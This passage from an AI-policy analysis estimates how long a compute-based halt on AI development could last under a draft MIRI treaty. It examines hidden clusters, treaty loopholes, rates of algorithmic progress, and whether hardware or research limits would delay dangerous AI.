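Power use would change in the same way. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts. If efficiency kept improving by 34% a year, the same capacity would draw about 2.6 kilowatts after five years, roughly as much as an electric kettle. For a well-funded developer who needs to stay hidden, efficiency matters more than price. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

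That suggests an evader with more than 16 chips is more realistic. At half of peak 8-bit speed, 100 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. A thousand running for two years could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly ten times what Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Evaders could also spread a training run over many permitted clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost $50 million at 2025 prices. After five years, they would cost $31 million if price-performance improved by 10% a year and $7 million if it improved by 49%. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or making the permitted clusters smaller. But smaller clusters would make inspections more intrusive.

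Shorter number formats create a small loophole. The draft measures a cluster by its operations per second times their bit length, but it counts every operation in a training run equally, whatever its bit length. A cluster at the limit could therefore do twice as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year instead of two. Each 4-bit operation contributes somewhat less to training, so the real advantage is smaller.

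### How fast do algorithms improve?

The figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Most newer estimates are higher, though very uncertain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability and estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach each level falls. As a rougher check, it compares earlier models with later ones that matched them using less computation, which gives about a tenfold reduction per year. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a similar direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the evidence and gives a best guess that includes later stages of training.

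| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Other estimates fall within the same broad range. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts software progress at about 6.3 times a year and the growth of computing at 4.5 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times.

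*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes and questions the apparent agreement among several estimates that put algorithmic progress at three to four times a year. Some of this agreement is probably coincidence, because the estimates measure different things. For example, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

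Scher's method depends on a few models at each level of ability, and the yearly factor was about 2 at one level and 30,000 at another. A critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. A comparison of two Chinese models also supports fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation.

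These numbers measure how quickly developers reproduce an ability that someone has already achieved. This is easier than achieving it first, because developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the model it was distilled from, using 3% of that model's training computation. But distillation doesn't help a developer surpass the best existing model.

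The right rate for a halt therefore depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If today's best models are already dangerous, or could easily become so, the catch-up rate applies and the top row of the duration table may be about right. If only models far more capable than today's would be dangerous, an evader would have nothing to copy, and a rate closer to three times a year seems more reasonable.

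Even at threefold progress a year, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement would probably need tightening before it came into force. MIRI set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP partly to stay below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. After one year of such progress, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 3 × 10²⁴ did before, and MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force.

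### Would algorithms keep improving without more chips?

A freeze on hardware could slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research, partly because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from small language models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed.

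Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, whose advantage grew with the size of the run. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, and only one twenty-ninth to reach a better level.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the much larger runs of 2023. Two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that the efficiency of small runs grew less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, while the usual estimate for large runs is 22,000-fold. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is a growth factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap lasts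 9 years if hardware improves 10% a year, compared with 3.9 years if algorithms improve threefold a year.

That would help a halt, but the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that the experiments didn't test improvements in training data. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent progress, partly because models' abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. An evader with a small cluster could still benefit from better data.

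Developers would also adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models algorithms that help only with enough computation and finds that AI abilities would eventually stagnate if computation stopped growing. But it adds that a long shortage might lead researchers to develop methods for small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that, in its model, small developers catch up with large ones in the long run unless shared algorithmic progress stops completely, though secrecy could slow them considerably.

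Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress from trends in computing and research labour, includes this effect. In an informal exercise in 2026, one of its modellers assumed that computing for training and experiments would stop growing at the start of 2027. The forecast date for an AI that can automate the coding work of AI research moved from 2030 to 2039, making the wait about four times as long. The next step, from that system to superintelligence, took well over five years instead of 1.3.

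Most of the delay comes from the assumption, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Computing for experiments has been growing about threefold a year, and the modeller attributed about 70% of the growth in research effort to this increase. If computing for experiments stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually fall to about 30% of its normal rate, averaging roughly half the normal rate over the first 12 years.

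If the normal rate is threefold a year, half that rate on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7 times a year, and 30% of it is about 1.4 times. With no hardware progress, a hundredfold gap would last 8 years at half the normal rate and 14 years at 30%, instead of 4.2 years at the full rate.

The remaining hardware progress would weaken this effect. If price-performance still improved by 25% a year under a process ceiling, researchers on a constant budget could buy 25% more computing for experiments each year. That would restore about a fifth of the growth in research effort that comes from threefold yearly growth in computing. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to research.

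The timing of the halt matters even more. When the modeller stopped growth at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, automated coding arrived about one year late instead of nine, because researchers would already have most of the chips they needed by 2029. The exercise also left out the possibility that AI could speed up hardware research.

AI tools are already increasing the supply of research labour. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. More labour would partly make up for fewer chips, but researchers would still need chips to test the extra ideas.

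### Is restricting hardware enough?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect that if algorithms improve threefold a year, any tolerable inspection system would last only "a few years", because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Barnett goes further and writes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The duration formula supports the first claim. An RTX 4090 gaming card does about a sixth as much training work per second as an H100, so 16 H100s equal about 96 of these cards. If algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year, one card could match today's 16 H100s after about four years, and no government could realistically inspect every gaming computer. Matching them would take two years at ten times a year and about 25 years at 1.2 times.

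Some people who favour a halt doubt that stopping chip production would add much time, because so many chips already exist. One estimate is that a worldwide stop on new processors would make the wait for dangerous AI 1.3 to 3 times as long. This is easy to check if computation and algorithms continue their recent trends until the stop. Suppose computation for the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold, and dangerous AI is five years away. If computation stopped growing today, algorithms alone would take about 12 years to get there:

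5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 12

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same calculation gives a little over 8 years. Hardware limits would therefore add three to seven years to a five-year wait, which is worthwhile but much less than the decades MIRI wants.

People disagree mainly about how much algorithmic progress depends on a growing supply of chips. Those who expect hardware limits alone to cause a long delay think it depends heavily on that supply. One rough guess is that half of algorithmic progress comes from hardware growth, so AI would advance at about a quarter of its current speed without that growth. This matches the first result from the AI Futures Model, though both estimates are informal.

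On the evidence so far, the length of a halt seems to depend on how much hardware progress remains, but the relationship is too uncertain to rely on. A freeze on hardware alone could plausibly last ten years or only two. Restricting research as well would make the longer outcome much more likely, and would also make a strict hardware freeze worthwhile. If algorithms improve threefold a year, cutting hardware progress from 49% to 10% adds less than a year of delay, which hardly justifies closing factories.

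Research limits would be harder to enforce than factory limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Barnett warns that this approach would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Slowing progress from a factor of 3 per year to a factor of 1.2 would mean stopping about five-sixths of it on a logarithmic scale, including secret work and improvements in data that look like ordinary business. No country has tried anything similar in a field this large.

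### What if progress isn't steady?

Progress in algorithms sometimes comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. That equals less than two years of normal progress at a rate of three times a year, or almost eleven years at 1.2 times a year.

A halt that relies on slow progress is therefore more vulnerable to unexpected discoveries. If algorithms improve by 20% a year and hardware by 10%, a hundredfold gap should last 17 years. One discovery as large as the transformer would cut that by seven years, perhaps with no warning. A new approach to AI that needed far less computation could end the halt at once, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research into alternatives to machine learning.

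Algorithmic progress could also slow down by itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the compute needed fell threefold every year for eight years, matching GPT-3 would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single V100 could do in under two weeks. Many people find this hard to believe, since a model has to absorb a certain amount of information however clever the training method. If there is a minimum amount of compute needed, long halts would last longer than the formula suggests, but nobody knows how low that minimum is.

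Governments could respond to faster progress by tightening the limits. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block it.

Halving the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 would offset about eight months of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or almost four years if it grows by 20% a year. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of even 16 H100s. A lower limit would affect more ordinary owners without necessarily catching more evaders.

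A proposal from September 2026 would set the limits by breakout time, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Governments would keep every developer at least two to three years away from a dangerous system and tighten the rules whenever that margin shrank. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware by 49%, then by the duration formula a three-year margin requires an evader to start with at most one ninetieth of the computation needed for such a system. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year and hardware by 10%, the evader could start with a little under half.
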